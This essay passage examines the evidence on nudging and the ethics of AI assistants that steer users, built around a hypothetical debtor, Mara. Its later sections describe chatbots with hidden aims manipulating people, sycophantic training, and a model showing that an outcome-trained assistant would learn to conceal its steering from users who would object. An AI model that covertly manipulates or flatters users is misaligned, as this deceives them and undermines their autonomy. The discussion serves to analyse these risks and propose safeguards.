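This question would matter less if nudges hardly worked. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 measured effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers call small to medium. But experiments that find nothing often stay unpublished, which makes the published average too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data by combining several statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely positive results are to be published, and others check whether small, imprecise studies report bigger effects.

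| Kind of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The evidence on structure is inconclusive, because the corrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. For financial decisions, the data were about 41 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not.

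*RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, relies less on statistical correction. It covers all 126 trials, successful or not, run by two of the largest American nudge units, the teams that test nudges for governments. The trials included 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic papers. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the difference. The 1.4-point effect is small for any one person, but it is real and costs little to produce across a population.

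The blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects to treating a corrected average near zero as proof that nudges do nothing. The models behind that average assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A curve centered near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire and that researchers hid those results. The data would also fit most nudges having little effect, a few having large effects and hardly any backfiring. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26.

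That last figure makes nudging look more effective than it is, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even when the whole curve averages zero. A government that picks one nudge for everyone can expect roughly the overall average. But the effects do vary, and anyone who can find out which nudges work on which people can do much better.

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to weaken it, but that its effect depends heavily on whether they already wanted the option it favors. Mara would like to be rid of the debt and would probably repay it if left alone, so a nudge she didn't notice might work rather well on her.

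### What people think of being nudged

Sunstein cites surveys in which large majorities in several countries approve of nudges toward healthy living. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, found majority support in most cases too, but they also looked for people who would resist. They asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a savings account that paid an attractive interest rate but tied up their money for ten years. Some could choose to put 8 percent of their salary into it every month. Others learned that the government had made employers enroll them automatically, but that they could opt out.

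| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join when the government was not involved | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Would stay in after the government enrolled them | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| The same, if first asked how they felt about the policy | 42% | 70% | 60% |

A default normally raises participation, since staying in takes no effort. Here it lowered participation in all three countries. Arad and Rubinstein think the government's push led some students to turn down an arrangement they would otherwise have chosen. That would be another case of reactance, very close to what Mara does.

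The evidence is indirect. Different students answered each version, so the study didn't observe anyone changing their mind, and the money was imaginary. Some students may have taken the government's involvement as a sign that the account had a catch, and refused it out of caution rather than defiance. Arad and Rubinstein also mention an earlier study in which alerting people to a default did not change what they did.

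More evidence about motives comes from reactions to a proposal to play background music in canteens that unconsciously steers people away from unhealthy food. Hardly anyone objected to the goal, yet between 55 and 67 percent preferred green labels on the healthy dishes even if the labels worked less well. Opponents of the music worried most about manipulation and about where such methods might lead. About half of those who did not oppose the music also worried about manipulation.

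### When the nudge learns

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a personalized nudge that a system keeps updating in response to what the person does, changes around her, and patterns across millions of other users. In *Hypernudge*, Yeung (2016) contrasts a speed hump, which slows ambulances and reckless drivers alike, with Google Maps, which recalculates the route as soon as a driver ignores a direction. She considers hypernudges an extraordinarily strong form of soft power, and she denies that a notice and an "I agree" button make them legitimate.

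Sunstein is more hopeful. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) describes AI tools that would help consumers overcome missing information and their own biases, with advice fitted to what each of them cares about. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that such tools can respect autonomy and dignity, but warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit the same biases, and calls for legal safeguards. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". That is the right worry in Mara's case, because her assistant is honest about the interest rate and is trying to improve her finances, so rules against greedy or deceitful companies would not stop it from steering her.

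Recent experiments confirm that chatbots can steer people, though their results differ on how much personalization adds. In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot. In the financial decisions, 62 percent of people whose chatbot had a hidden aim shifted toward a harmful option, compared with 36 percent of those with a neutral chatbot. Giving the chatbot with a hidden aim a set of psychological tactics did not make it more effective.

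In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved toward its side were 81 percent higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. But in a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalization mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

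These studies measured changes in what people thought or how they rated their options. None separately analyzed people who hate being steered, and such people give a learning system an unusual incentive.

Take the earlier model of Mara in which she values going against advice at 3 units. She repays 27 percent of the time if the assistant openly recommends it, and 88 percent of the time if it says nothing. Now suppose that a clever framing, such as listing her debt beside a photo of the holiday she is saving for, would raise this to 95 percent if she didn't notice the steering. If she did notice, she would react as she does to open advice. With *q* as the chance that she notices, the framing beats silence only when

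0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.27 × *q* > 0.88

which requires *q* to be below about 0.10. So an assistant that learns from results will discard every framing that Mara spots more than one time in ten, and will keep the ones she misses. Nobody has to instruct it to hide anything. Her easygoing neighbor responds to an open nudge as well as to a hidden one, so with him there is no such pressure. The assistant would learn to be most secretive with exactly those users who would object most. The 95 percent is invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it.

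### Rules for acceptable influence

The obvious remedy is for the app to disclose that it has filled in the repayment because plan A costs less. For most people, little of the nudge's benefit would be lost, if it is true that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges. Disclosure would give Mara back her decision, but she might clear the box in defiance when she would have repaid unprompted. It therefore makes nudging her honest but not useful, and an empty box would be better for her finances. A general statement in the terms of service that the bank "may personalize your experience" would be no use, because she wouldn't learn from it what was happening when she tapped "continue".

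An easy way to opt out has a similar weakness, because people can clear a checked box only if they notice it. A standing setting that turns off all steering on money matters would serve Mara better, since she could decide once, knowingly, and would not have to keep watching for nudges.

Some people think assistants should influence users only by giving reasons. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want an assistant to explain briefly why it is pushing back, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. This suits Mara's temperament, but she has already heard the reasons and accepts them, so the assistant has nothing to add, and repeating them would only pressure her.

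Defenders of nudging reply that framing is unavoidable, because one plan has to come first on the screen. They are right, but the assistant can still pick the order without regard to its effect on Mara, such as by listing the plans alphabetically or using the same order for every customer. She can reasonably object to an order that the assistant chose because it would steer her.

Friction, such as a confirmation screen or a waiting period, is easiest to justify before an act that she can't undo. It would apply to her five-year lock but not to plan B, which she can reverse any day. But friction can also be a nudge, even if the app's designers don't call it one. If leaving the money idle takes four screens and repaying takes one, the app is steering her toward repaying. The designers could check for this by asking whether they would require the same steps for an equally irreversible choice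 that they approved of.

Some people would consent to being nudged. Ted would gladly sign up for gruesome pictures. Anderson and colleagues suggest that users choose between a concierge, who does as they ask, a collaborator, who thinks with them, and a coach, who challenges them. Mara might want a coach for her running and a concierge for her bank account. She could even agree to hidden nudges by telling the assistant to do whatever works to get her to the gym, and then the steering would carry out her own decision. Such an agreement should cover only the subject she named, and users must not be nudged toward a mode. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer that choice, and they want auditors to check them.

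Whether the assistant may nudge Mara depends mostly on her consent. If she has agreed to be nudged, even a concealed nudge may be acceptable. Without her consent, disclosing the nudge and giving her a way to opt out mostly help her resist something the assistant didn't need to try.

### Training an assistant for the long run

Anderson and colleagues want the coach to differ in training as well as tone. Companies now train assistants largely on which reply people prefer in the moment, which rewards flattery. Anderson and colleagues cite one study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but became no happier, and another in which sycophantic models made people more dependent. They propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. With the user's permission, this mode would ask days or weeks later whether she regretted a decision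 or had made progress toward her goals, and training would favor the conversations that turned out better.

The proposal is voluntary, and users could always overrule the coach, so it is much milder than the paternalism Mara fears. Its weakness is the measurement. Suppose she signs up for help with her debt, and the coach's patient encouragement lowers the value she puts on defying advice from 3 units by 0.1 a week. After ten weeks it is down to 2, and she follows the advice from then on. She repays the card, feels no regret and gives the coach the top rating. She may have outgrown a silly habit, or the coach may have worn her down, but the follow-up survey would look the same either way. Her power to overrule the coach doesn't protect her, since she no longer wants to use it.

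Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI that learns what someone wants also helps produce it. They would let a system act on its best estimate of a person's well-being only within limits. Among other things, it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should leave her more options when it is unsure what she wants.

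One of their limits, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person not reject the way things went when she looks back at the end. By itself this would not help Mara, because the docile Mara of week ten would endorse everything. Another, *bounded influence*, is more useful. It compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with what they would have been under some baseline policy, π₀:

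Δ(*t*) = distance between her preferences at time *t* under π and under π₀

The assistant must keep this gap below a fixed cap at all times and keep its sum over time within a budget. If Mara's taste for defiance would have stayed at 3 without the coach, a cap of 0.5 would halt the coaching after five weeks, before it changed what she does. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula is stricter. A speed limit of 0.1 a week would let the coach continue until her taste for defiance was gone.

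The baseline is a problem because nobody can observe what Mara would be like if she had never had a coach. A company would have to estimate this from similar customers, and measure a trait that she may not reveal. A cap also blocks changes for the better. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention works badly for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also consider an even more cautious rule, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They report that this rule would often result in doing nothing.

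An ordinary assistant that flatters its users also changes them, so doing nothing is not neutral. Anderson and colleagues are right that somebody should measure what happens after the conversation ends, and Kanwal and Tran are right that the person's later satisfaction cannot be the only measure. The two proposals would fit together better if users said at the start how they wanted to change. If Mara asked the coach to make her less prickly, the drop from 3 to 2 would be progress. If she asked only for help with her debt, the same drop would be a side effect, and the company should count it against the coach even if she no longer minds.
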